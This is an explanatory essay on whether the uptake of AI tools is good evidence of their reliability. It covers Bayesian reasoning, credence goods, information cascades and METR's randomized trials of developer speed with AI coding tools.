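# Is deployment uptake a trustworthy signal of model reliability and capability?

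## What adoption figures measure and when they could be evidence of competence

The uptake, or adoption, of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is how widely or heavily people use it. Technology companies announce uptake figures, statistical agencies estimate them through surveys, and buyers, journalists and officials often take a large figure as a sign that the system works. This inference has some merit, because hundreds of millions of people would probably not keep returning to a product that was useless to them. But a system can be popular without being correct, and how much can be inferred about its correctness from its popularity depends on facts that adoption figures leave out, namely who chose the tool, why they chose it, and whether its users could tell a good answer from a bad one.

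### What the figures count

"Uptake" can refer to several measures. Sign-ups are accounts opened, including any that were never used again. Active users are the people who used the system in a given day, week or month. Queries are requests to the system, so one heavy user or automated program can generate as many as thousands of light users. Spending is the money paid for the system, often by an employer rather than the user. Retention is the share of users who still use the system after a set period, such as ninety days. Share of output is the portion of finished work, such as lines of code, that came from the system. Companies can measure it using telemetry, which automatically logs how people use a tool.

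Adoption figures differ widely even within one country and one season. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares three American surveys from late 2025. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper (2026), adds a figure that weights each firm by its number of employees.

| What the survey counted, late 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
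| US firms that use AI in any business function | 18% |
| The same, with firms weighted by employment | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI at work at all | 41% |
| Workers who used it at work at least once in the past week | 35% |
| Workers who used it at work daily in the past week | 12% |
| Labour force working at firms that have adopted AI | 78% |

None of these figures is a mistake. Most American firms are tiny but together employ a minority of workers, which explains much of the gap between 18% and 78%. The wording of survey questions explains some of the rest. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". When it changed this to "any of its business functions", reported adoption in manufacturing rose by 7.5 percentage points, more than doubling. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes European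 firms' apparent lead over American ones to a broader question in the European survey. Allen also suspects that senior executives now feel some pressure to report AI use as an efficiency measure, though he leaves open how much this matters.

Evaluators usually want to know a system's capability, reliability, failure rate or uplift rather than its adoption. Capability is what a system can do on a defined task under stated conditions. Reliability is how consistently it does a task correctly across the uses people put it to. A system that solves a hard problem on one attempt in five is capable of solving it but unreliable. The failure rate is the number of errors divided by the number of uses, for the same period and population. Uplift is the difference a tool makes to the speed or quality of a person's work, compared with working without it. A reliable tool can still give no uplift, for instance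 if checking its answers takes as long as doing the job by hand.

### How researchers measure uplift

Usage logs cannot show uplift, because uplift compares what people achieved with a tool to what they would have achieved without it, and the second never happened. The usual remedy is a randomized trial, which assigns people or tasks by chance to use the tool or go without. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to record, so a difference too large to be luck can be attributed to the tool. Without random assignment, there is nearly always a selection effect, meaning that the results are distorted because the people or tasks observed differ from those left out. For example, enthusiasts adopt a tool early and reserve it for the jobs it does well.

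Two groups will always differ somewhat by chance, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval, which is a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. An interval for uplift that runs from −2% to 10% is compatible with a small loss, no effect, or a decent gain. The interval accounts only for chance, so a survey of a million self-selected users will produce a very narrow interval that may be centered on the wrong number.

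*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, that looked at both whether people followed a chatbot's advice and whether their well-being improved. The researchers randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular chatbot models. In eight versions, GPT-4o gave advice on health, careers or relationships; in the ninth, the control, people chatted about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, but their well-being was no better than that of the people who had talked about hobbies.

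That result comes from a single short conversation, and advice might improve things other than well-being. Oddly, 59.5% of the control group reported following advice from a chat about hobbies, so "I followed its advice" seems to be a rather loose self-report (a user's own account of a tool's effect, rather than a measurement). Self-reports can also be wrong about quantities that sound easier to judge. In a randomized trial, for example, software developers misjudged their own speed.

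### The case for trusting uptake

Uptake could be evidence of competence because people drop tools that do not work. A user who comes back every day, or a customer who renews a contract, has backed a judgment with time or money, which a survey respondent has not. Users also submit material that no test designer thought of, such as badly scanned forms and questions that mix two languages. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, covers only what its makers put in. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system can post a high accuracy score and still do badly on other data, because the data behind it were biased or narrow.

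Large-scale use is especially helpful for exposing rare errors. A fault that appears once in 100,000 uses has about a 1% chance of showing up in a benchmark of 1,000 questions, but will appear about a hundred times in ten million real uses. If the fault is serious and users recognise it, word should spread, so a system that has kept its users through ten million uses has passed a test that would be too expensive for any laboratory to run.

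Everything hangs on "if users recognise it". A likelihood ratio makes that condition exact. It compares how probable the evidence is under two hypotheses, here that a system is reliable and that it is not:

likelihood ratio = P(adopted if reliable) / P(adopted if unreliable)

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the prior odds that a system is reliable by the ratio of the probability that a reliable system would be widely adopted to the probability that an unreliable one would. Suppose an observer starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the ratio is 1.33, and learning of wide adoption raises the observer's estimate to 57%. If the unreliable system's probability is only 0.1, the ratio is 8 and the estimate rises to 89%. The adoption figure is the same in both cases, and it doesn't show how likely an unreliable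 system was to be adopted as widely.

A poor system is more likely to be widely adopted when employers install it for everyone, when it comes free with software people already have, or when it has a famous brand. A system with these advantages may well be excellent, but its user numbers are weak evidence of that.

Repeated adoptions can add up to strong evidence if refusals are also counted and people judge the system independently, with evidence to judge it by. Adoption totals rarely establish either condition. Suppose the probabilities 0.8 and 0.6 apply to individual people who judge independently. Ten adoptions in a row then multiply to a ratio of about 18, which raises a 50% prior to 95%. But each person who considers the system and declines contributes a ratio of 0.2/0.4, or one half, which is enough to cancel more than two adoptions. If no user can see the system's errors, each adoption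 has a ratio of 1, so no number of adoptions changes the prior.

### Whether users can see the errors

In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can inspect before they pay, from experience goods, whose quality they learn through use. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot readily judge even after use. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good, wine as an experience good, and car repairs and medical treatment as credence goods. They note that the literature uses "credence good" in two senses. In the first, buyers can tell whether their problem went away but not whether they needed what the expert sold them. In the second, quality is expensive to check after purchase. An AI system's answer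 to a legal or medical question is a credence good mostly in the second sense.

Buyers can judge a search good before adopting it, so an unreliable one is unlikely to be adopted, and even sign-ups are some evidence of reliability. Buyers have to use an experience good to judge it, so sign-ups are weak evidence, but retention is much stronger evidence because disappointed users leave. With a credence good, users often can't tell that the product is unreliable even after using it, so they may stay, and retention loses most of its value as evidence too.

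The class depends on the user and the task as much as on the product. Running a program reveals a crash but not a subtle security hole. A lawyer can take the time to look up a case that a chatbot cites, but a layperson may not know where to look. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied Reddit users who take legal questions to AI systems, and found that the advice influenced them because it seemed credible, not because it was accurate. A minority cross-checked answers between models, and some asked other Reddit users before acting. Others acted because the answer was reassuring and sounded like a lawyer. Expertise also matters when the seller is human. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician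 or a member of a physician's family.

When buyers cannot judge quality, competition does not reliably make adoption evidence of it. Dulleck and colleagues had 936 people act as buyers and sellers, under varying rules, in a laboratory market for a credence good, whose quality buyers cannot fully judge even after buying it. Letting buyers choose among sellers drove prices down and brought trade to its maximum, but it made the market more efficient only when sellers were also liable for supplying a good enough product. Without liability, they often supplied a poor one. Reputation also had little effect. The same paper describes earlier experiments with an experience good, whose quality buyers learn through use, in which both reputation and competition raised efficiency. The human sellers in the credence-good market could gain by cheating, while AI errors mostly have other causes, so the findings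 about sellers may not apply to AI. The finding that buyers go on trading because they cannot see what they got seems more likely to apply.

One experiment comes close to measuring the likelihood ratio. Erlei and colleagues gave 330 people thirty decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, people could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones about 15%. The share of bad systems was 30%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. After each decision, people learned whether the answer was correct, which is better feedback than most AI users get.

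Uptake loosely followed quality. People who saw either no information about the systems or only an accuracy score handed over 60% of decisions when few systems were bad, 48% in the middle condition, and 33% when nearly all were bad. One handed-over decision therefore has a likelihood ratio of 60/33, or about 1.8, as evidence that it came from the market with few bad systems rather than the one where nearly all were bad. This is closer to the weak example above than to the strong one.

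In the comparison group, thirty people faced the market with 90% bad systems but could see which systems were good. They avoided the bad ones almost entirely, yet still delegated only 58% of their decisions. An observer who saw only that uptake was about 60% therefore couldn't have told whether the market was mostly good or mostly bad but accurately labelled. In the two better markets, showing people the accuracy scores increased the number of correct answers while delegation stayed about the same. The experiment probably understates how much users learn in ordinary life, because the pool of systems changed after every decision and nobody could settle on a favourite. Someone who uses one product for a year has a better chance of learning its faults, provided they are visible.

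### When adopters copy one another

The independence assumption fails when people adopt because others have. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that it can fail badly even when everyone reasons correctly. In an informational cascade, people rationally ignore their own evidence and copy earlier adopters.

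Suppose a tool is equally likely to be good or bad, and people decide one after another whether to adopt it. Each person has a private impression that is right two times in three, and sees earlier people's choices but not their impressions. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

The first person follows her impression. If she adopts and the second person's impression is also favourable, he adopts; if his is unfavourable, the two cancel and he tosses the coin. If both adopt, the third person knows that the first impression was favourable and that the second probably was too. Together these outweigh a single unfavourable impression, so she adopts regardless of her own. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was, so he adopts too, as does everyone after him. If the first two people choose differently, their impressions cancel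 and the third person follows her own, as the first did.

The chance of ending up wrong follows from the first two moves. Say the tool is good.

- Both adopt with probability 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9.
- Both reject it with probability 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9.
- They split with the remaining probability of 2/9, and the process restarts.

The odds of a right cascade over a wrong one are therefore 5 to 2, so the eventual cascade is wrong with probability 2/7, about 29%. The general formula in the 1992 paper, for impressions that are right with probability p, is (p − 2)(p − 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)], which also gives 2/7 at p = 2/3. By symmetry, if the tool is bad, the probability that everybody ends up adopting it is the same.

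That result does not depend on the number of adopters, so a cascade of ten million people is wrong as often as a cascade of fifty. A cascade towards the tool has a likelihood ratio of (5/7)/(2/7), or 2.5, compared with 2 for one person's private impression. Somebody who follows the crowd is right 71% of the time, and somebody who ignores it and relies on a single impression is right 67% of the time. If people had been able to see each other's impressions as well as their choices, they would have converged on the truth.

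People also don't need to observe each other's choices individually. The 1992 paper points out that a summary such as aggregate sales can have the same effect, if it shows the balance of adoptions over rejections. A published adoption figure can therefore help cause the adoption it reports. There is some evidence of this outside the model. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), describes an experiment with several separate online music markets in which people could see what others had downloaded. The popularity rankings of the same songs were only weakly correlated across markets.

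The model's conclusions weaken when its assumptions change. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) notes that wrong cascades do not form when there is no limit to how strong a private signal can be, because someone eventually has strong enough evidence to go against the crowd. It also reports that most people in laboratory tests behave as the theory predicts, but many do not, and those who stubbornly trust their own impressions can help everyone else. The model also leaves out the possibility that adopters try the tool and complain about it. That omission matters a great deal for an experience good but much less for a credence good, because its users may never complain.

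Cascades are also easy to break because they rest on so little evidence. In the 1992 paper's example, where each person's impression is right three times in four, people end up in the correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public signal per thousand people, no more accurate than one person's impression, raises that figure to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. A modest published test can therefore be better evidence about a model than its adoption by another million users.

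### Counting failures

Critics of a system often rely on a different count, the number of failures on record, and it misleads in its own way. Four quantities produce it:

recorded failures = uses × failure rate × detection rate × share reported

The detection rate is the share of real errors that somebody notices, and the share reported is the fraction of those that reach whoever keeps the record. A court database of fabricated citations contains only the ones somebody caught. The table shows three hypothetical years.

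| | Uses | Failure rate | Detection rate | Share reported | Recorded failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10,000 | 5% | 20% | 50% | 50 |
| Year 2 | 40,000 | 3% | 20% | 50% | 120 |
| Year 3 | 40,000 | 6% | 5% | 50% | 60 |

Between the first year and the second, the system improves, but the number of recorded errors more than doubles because use has quadrupled. Then the failure rate doubles, but the number of recorded errors falls by half because users notice fewer of the mistakes, perhaps since the wrong answers now read more smoothly.

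Uptake data are necessary here, because calculating a failure rate requires the number of uses, but they are not sufficient. If someone knew only that there were 40,000 uses and 60 recorded failures, that 50% of detected failures were reported, and that between 5% and 50% of failures were detected, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 6%.

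## Randomized trials of developer speed

Software developers' continued use of an AI tool should be some evidence of its quality, because they can run the code it writes and many use it for hours every day, so they should find most of its faults quickly. But lost time is harder to notice than a crash, because a developer has to guess how long the same job would have taken by hand. In early 2025, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that studies what AI systems can do, ran a randomized trial that compared such guesses with recorded working times.

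### The 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had five years' experience with their project, and the projects were about ten years old and had more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

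Most of the developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat window and an agent that can search and edit files. They mainly ran it with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic models that were near the frontier then but have long been superseded. Nearly all the developers (93%) had used tools like ChatGPT before, but only 44% had used Cursor, so METR gave them some basic training.

1. Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and split up any that seemed likely to take more than two hours.
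2. For each job, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and how long without.
3. A simulated coin flip allowed or barred AI for that job. If it allowed AI, the developer could use any AI tool or none. If it barred AI, the developer could not use generative AI at all.
4. The developer did the jobs in any order, usually while recording the screen, and submitted each one to the project's normal review.
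5. The developer wrote down the time spent on the job, both before the review and on changes that the reviewer asked for.

Because the developers defined their jobs before the jobs were randomly assigned, they could not steer the easy ones towards AI or make AI look productive by splitting one job into several afterwards. They completed 246 jobs, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it barred, at an average of two hours each.

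METR measured the effect as the percentage change in time:

S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI barred] − 1

E stands for the expected, or average, value. S is negative when AI saves time. If jobs average two hours without AI, S is −50% when they average one hour with it and +50% when they average three.

The developers took longer when they could use AI. The plain averages differ by 34%, but the jobs randomly assigned to the AI side were slightly harder, judging by the forecasts that the developers made before the coin flips. The researchers corrected for this with a regression, which compares jobs of similar forecast difficulty, and estimated that jobs took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as +2% to +39%. The slowdown could have been trivial or severe, but the data are very hard to reconcile with a saving of the size that people expected.

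| Who judged the effect of AI | Change in time per job |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecasting | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecasting | −38% |
| The developers, before doing the jobs | −24% |
| The developers, after the study | −20% |
| Recorded times | +19% (+2% to +39%) |

The experts' forecasts were less accurate than the developers', even though the experts had a detailed description of the study and could earn up to $50, or in some cases $100, for accuracy.

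After finishing all the work, the developers estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time. According to the recorded times, a job that took 119 minutes with AI would have taken about 100 minutes by hand. If AI had cut the time by 20%, the same job would have taken about 149 minutes by hand. The developers' forecasts for individual jobs correlated fairly well with how long the jobs took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, where 1 is a perfect match), so they were reasonably good at estimating time in general. Their mistake was in estimating how a job's time with AI compared with the time it would have taken without it.

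The recorded times were also self-reported, but this is a smaller weakness than it may seem. Developers only had to know how long they worked, because random assignment provided the comparison. If everybody left out a tenth of their time, both averages would shrink by a tenth and S would stay the same. Only an error that differs between the two conditions can distort S, such as miscounting the minutes spent waiting for an AI agent. The developers knew which condition they were in, so they could have skewed their logs to fit their beliefs, but they believed that AI made them faster, so this bias would have hidden a slowdown.

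### Why they were slower, and why they carried on

Developers kept using AI despite the slowdown. In the screen recordings that the researchers labelled, they used it on about five in six of the jobs that allowed it, and retention on Cursor was high. Becker and colleagues point out that, since AI was optional on these jobs, one might expect S never to rise above zero, because people who noticed that the tool was slowing them down would stop using it. Someone with only the usage logs would have seen skilled professionals repeatedly choosing the product, and might well have concluded that it made them faster.

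The researchers examined 20 possible explanations, using surveys, interviews and 143 hours of labelled recordings. They found support for five, evidence against six, and unclear or no evidence for the other nine.

Over-optimism is one of the five factors, and it explains why people kept using the tool. The other four concern the work. Developers were slowed down more on tasks they considered themselves expert in. Some found AI very helpful on unfamiliar tasks, and one estimated that it saved him three hours on a feature he had never used before. The projects were also large and complicated, and developers reported that the models handled this badly, for instance by making stray changes in other parts of the code. The models lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why a strange-looking line had to stay so that older versions would still work. They were also unreliable. Developers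 accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to the AI's code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the result and solved it by hand.

The recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's work took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%. They were also idle a little more often.

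Some of the nine unresolved explanations would change what the result means. Several developers said that being in a study led them to overuse AI. If so, the trial overstates the slowdown in normal work, although developers who said they used AI as usual were slowed by a similar amount. Developers may also have done more than the job required when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast length of the job, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and the extra code may not have been useful. They may also have traded speed for ease, since some said that working with AI took less effort. People might reasonably keep using a tool that slows them slightly if it makes work less tiring, so their continued use would be good evidence that the tool makes work easier, but not that it makes work faster.

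The evidence went against several possible explanations for the result: cheating (three cases in 54 recordings), outdated models, an unfamiliar editor, abandoned jobs, and the choice of outcome measure or statistical method. Becker and colleagues call this analysis speculative and warn that a trial of this size cannot reliably test so many explanations at once.

The sixteen developers were unusual in working on mature projects they knew intimately, and they were probably close to the hardest group for an AI tool to help. The paper does not claim that AI slowed most developers down, even in early 2025, and its results are compatible with large gains on new or unfamiliar code. It also left open the possibility that better models would soon speed up the same people on the same projects. The 19% figure is now out of date as a measure of AI coding tools. The finding about self-estimates depends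 less on the models, because the developers misjudged how long their work would take without one.

### Earlier trials and what they measured

Most earlier experiments had found that AI made developers more productive. Becker and colleagues compare six of them, which fall into two groups by what the researchers counted.

Some trials measured developers' speed on set tasks. Peng and colleagues (2023) asked developers to write a very basic web server that passed a series of automated tests, and found that those with an AI assistant were 56% faster. Paradis and colleagues (2024) found a 21% speed-up from AI on a coding task at a company. Weber and colleagues (2024) found that developers with AI tools met task requirements at a 65% higher rate.

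Giving everyone the same task makes for a clean comparison, but it can hide how much the task differs from ordinary work. Programs like a simple web server appear many times in the text that models learn from, and a new one has no ten-year history that could confuse a newcomer. Automatic tests also miss much of what reviewers care about. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish edition of its research notes, reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions by recent AI agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark.

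The other group of studies measured output on real work. In field experiments at companies, Cui and colleagues (2025) found 26% more output, measured in pull requests (bundles of changes that a developer submits for review). Gambacorta and colleagues (2024) found a 55% increase in output, and Yeverechyahu and colleagues (2025) found 37%.

These studies avoid artificial tasks, but the size of a pull request and the number of lines a task takes can change when developers start using AI. If a developer used to submit one change of 300 lines and now submits three of 100, the number of pull requests triples even though the software is the same. If AI writes in 150 lines what a person would have written in 100, the line count rises by half. A measured increase in output may be real, but these studies cannot easily show how much of it is.

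METR's measure, time per job on jobs defined in advance, avoids both problems, but it leaves out jobs that a developer would only take on with AI and doesn't capture differences in the quality of finished work, such as better tests and documentation. The studies also differ in their subjects and tools. Peng's and Cui's teams studied weaker models than those in METR's trial but found gains, while METR found a loss. This suggests that the kind of work and the choice of measure mattered more than the quality of the model.

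### The follow-up and the people who would not take part

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see how the effect was changing. By then, many developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole job with little supervision. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. The coin flip worked as before, but METR paid $50 an hour instead of $150.

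METR published the results in February 2026, and they point towards a speed-up. Returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI (interval −38% to +9%), and new recruits took 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, but the returning developers' interval overlaps the first trial's only between +2% and +9%, so AI's effect on developer speed had probably improved since early 2025.

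The figures are easy to misquote. METR writes the result for returning developers as "a speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means less time, as in the formula for S. An 18% reduction in time is about a 22% increase in productivity, because a developer who needs 82 minutes for what used to take 100 gets through about 22% more work in an hour. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objected to posts that announced an 18% productivity boost on the grounds that METR itself considers the data too compromised to support a reliable figure.

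METR's main concern was that some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them by hand. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

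A made-up example shows how this affects the estimate. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which would take two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and halves the time for the other four. If she submits all ten, the average time with AI is 1.6 hours, a saving of 20%. If she keeps back two of the four that AI helps with, the average over the remaining eight is 1.75 hours, and the saving appears to be 12.5%. If she keeps back all four, the measured saving is zero. A fair coin flip doesn't correct this, because the trial can only compare the tasks that developers submit, and they are submitting the ones where AI matters least. The estimate is also too low when the developers who gain most from AI don't take part.

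Lowering pay from $150 to $50 an hour made the problem worse, because developers had less reason to give up a favourite tool. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks tended to be long, leaving them out would make the average time without AI too short and understate the benefit of AI. Agents also made time harder to record, because a developer who does other work while an agent runs has no obvious way to divide the time between the two tasks. This error could overstate or understate the benefit of AI.

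METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the speed-up, and that developers were likely getting more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. The refusals and withheld tasks involved a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the missing developers are likely the most active users of AI, whom METR would most like to study.

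Adoption therefore provided information here that the trial had lost. A developer who turns down paid work on tasks of her own choosing, because she would have to do half of it without AI, is giving up money to avoid working without the tool. But her refusal is evidence of what she expects from the tool, and the developers in the first trial had also expected to save time and had kept using the tool, yet they were slower. Comfort also affects the decision. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which suggests that he both thought it was slower and hated it. METR also cut the pay at the same time as the tools improved, so it is unclear how much of the rise in refusals came from better tools.

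### What developers say they gain

As its trials ran into difficulties, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students, and published the results in May. The median respondent said that AI made work three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

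METR had reason to ask about value separately. In a note on how people change their work when AI becomes available, METR (2026) distinguishes old tasks, which a person would do in a typical day without AI, from new tasks, which she does once she has it. It expects the following order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

The order follows if people choose their work sensibly. The left-hand side holds because a worker with AI could do her old tasks faster, so any new work she switches to should be worth at least as much as those tasks done faster. The right-hand side holds because, without AI, she chose her old tasks over doing the new ones slowly, so the old tasks must have been worth at least as much as the new ones done slowly.

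The survey report gives an example of how a large speed-up can add little value. Someone spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 120 hours by hand, and AI makes no difference to the other 36 hours. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 156 hours, so she can accurately say that she worked 3.9 times as fast. But she would never have spent 120 hours on that website, and it may not be worth much. METR suspects that people who report large speed-ups are often thinking of tasks like this. It also thinks the tasks in its own trials fell somewhere between those developers did before AI and those they take on with it, which makes the trial results harder to interpret too.

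METR gives several reasons why even the value figures may be too high. In its first trial, developers overestimated the time saved by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that finding, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR leans weakly towards the view that they were better calibrated, though they may have overcorrected. Answers to two of the value questions should also have roughly matched but did not.

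METR also looked more closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was somewhat suspicious of two others. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this increased speed or quantity more than value. It could not judge the last two.

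The sample is also a problem, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who answer a long survey about AI may well have strong views on it. METR removed ten respondents who gave inconsistent or impossible answers, which filters out some careless answers but not sincere mistakes, which can be consistent. Developers in the first trial, for example, gave fairly consistent estimates of the time they saved, 24% beforehand and 20% afterwards.

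Looking back to March 2025, the median survey respondent put the gain in value from AI at 1.3 times. METR notes that this roughly matches how much the developers in its first trial, which was centred on that month, believed AI had sped them up. Their recorded times implied that they had worked at about 0.84 times their normal speed when using AI. This doesn't refute the survey respondents, who were a much broader group, many of whom may have gained in March 2025. But it shows that people's remembered gains can match other people's impressions even when the only available measurement shows a slowdown.

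The survey and the second trial also gave very different results. A threefold speed-up means 67% less time, whereas the returning developers in the trial took 18% less. Even the favourable end of their interval, 38% less time, is only a 1.6-fold speed-up. Exaggeration probably explains part of the difference. But the survey respondents also had newer tools and could count tasks they had taken on because of AI, while the trial had lost many of the tasks where AI helped most. Nobody knows how much each of these factors contributed.

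METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of that month's salary. Nobody had to pay, an AI model estimated the salaries, and some respondents named sums above their entire estimated wage. METR treats the result as weak evidence, but still considers surveys worth running because they are cheap and can reach people inside AI companies. Later in 2026, it examined employee surveys, among other materials, for an assessment of Anthropic that *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises.

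### Trials that nobody has a reason to refuse

If people will not work without AI, a trial can give everyone AI and randomize which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a research note from November, describes a pilot that did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, which gives an existing AI model further training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

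This design avoids much of what spoiled the second trial. METR chose the task, so participants couldn't hold back a favourite, and nobody had to give up AI. The script's running time also gives an objective score, so the result depends less on participants' own judgment.

The pilot's 1.8 figure compares one model with another. Because no group worked without AI, the pilot cannot show how much either model helps compared with none. It also used a single task with a clear numerical target, where an agent can try something, check the score and try again, but much of a developer's job has no such score.

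A speed-up calculated in this way also depends on how progress slows over the day. Suppose people with Opus 4.6 had made nearly all their improvements by the fifth hour and very few after that. People with Fable 5 who were slightly ahead at that point would then count as almost twice as fast, though the two scripts would be nearly equal. METR calls the study a pilot of a method, and its research notes go through less review than its full reports, so the exact figure deserves less weight than the design.

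Another solution is to recruit people who are not yet attached to the tool. In March 2026, Anthropic began a trial with quantitative social scientists, who write code to analyse data, and recruited only those who had not adopted coding agents. It randomly chose 400 of them to receive two months of free access to its own agent, Claude Code, and surveyed them and a control group over six months. It also followed about 250 researchers who had already adopted coding agents on their own.

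Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that researchers who chose to use coding agents produced more research than those who didn't, and that an automated grader rated their work more highly. But researchers randomly given access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group and did not submit or post more papers. Part of the voluntary adopters' lead may therefore have existed before they used the agents, because productive researchers are quicker to take up new methods.

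However, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Many people in the control group used AI anyway, so the two groups' habits differed only modestly. For example, 25% of the control group used it to clean data, compared with 34% of those with free access. The voluntary adopters also had longer to learn the tool, and six months is a short time to start and finish a social science project and write the paper.

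## Coding agents inside companies and AI laboratories

Randomized trials of coding tools have become hard to run because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Companies that give coding agents to hundreds or thousands of engineers have logs of who used an agent and when, and archives of the code each person produced before and after. But the engineers usually chose when to start, so researchers have to estimate what the same people would have produced without the agent.

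Researchers also have to choose what to count as output. A developer, or an agent working for her, writes lines of code and saves them in small bundles called commits. She groups commits into a pull request, which a colleague reviews and, if he accepts it, merges into the project. The team periodically packages the project as a release, which people may or may not use. Agent use and lines of code are the easiest to count, but they come long before anything a customer would notice.

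### Who adopts first

In early 2026, Microsoft offered its engineers two coding agents that run from the command line, a text window for giving a computer instructions. They were Copilot CLI, made by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, and Anthropic's Claude Code. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) analysed the records of tens of thousands of engineers from 5 January to 29 April. Studies of public code can identify adopters only by the traces that some tools leave, so they count users who leave no trace as non-users. Microsoft knew which engineers had access to Copilot CLI, and its logs showed which of them used it.

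The researchers studying who tried Copilot CLI excluded engineers with access to Claude Code, since they already had an alternative. Each week, they compared engineers who opened the tool for the first time with those who still had not, allowing for differences between divisions. Colleagues' use was the best predictor of whether an engineer tried the tool. If more than a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager had used it in the previous two weeks, an engineer's odds of trying it were 216% higher than if none had. If the engineer's own manager used it, the odds were 82% higher.

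An information cascade would produce this pattern, but it could also arise because colleagues often do similar work, so a tool that suits one may suit the rest, or because they can see each other's results as well as choices. Whatever the cause, a thousand first uses at Microsoft were weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgments would have been.

Staying with the tool depended less on colleagues. The researchers counted engineers as retained if they used Copilot CLI on at least five of the 14 days from their first use. The same high level of use among colleagues was associated with 66% higher odds of staying, and a manager's use with 22% higher odds. Engineers who had previously used Copilot in their code editor were more likely to try the new tool, but their odds of staying with it were 12% to 15% lower, perhaps because some were satisfied with the editor version.

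The busiest engineers, who had been creating at least two pull requests a week, were more likely to try the agent and to keep using it. Simply comparing users with non-users would therefore credit the agent with productivity its users already had. Murphy-Hill and colleagues instead estimated how many pull requests adopters of either agent would have merged without it, and found that they merged about 24% more. The gain lasted through the four months, so it was probably more than a novelty effect. But Microsoft did not assign the agents at random, and part of the gain could come from timing, for instance if engineers tended to start using an agent just as a busy period began.

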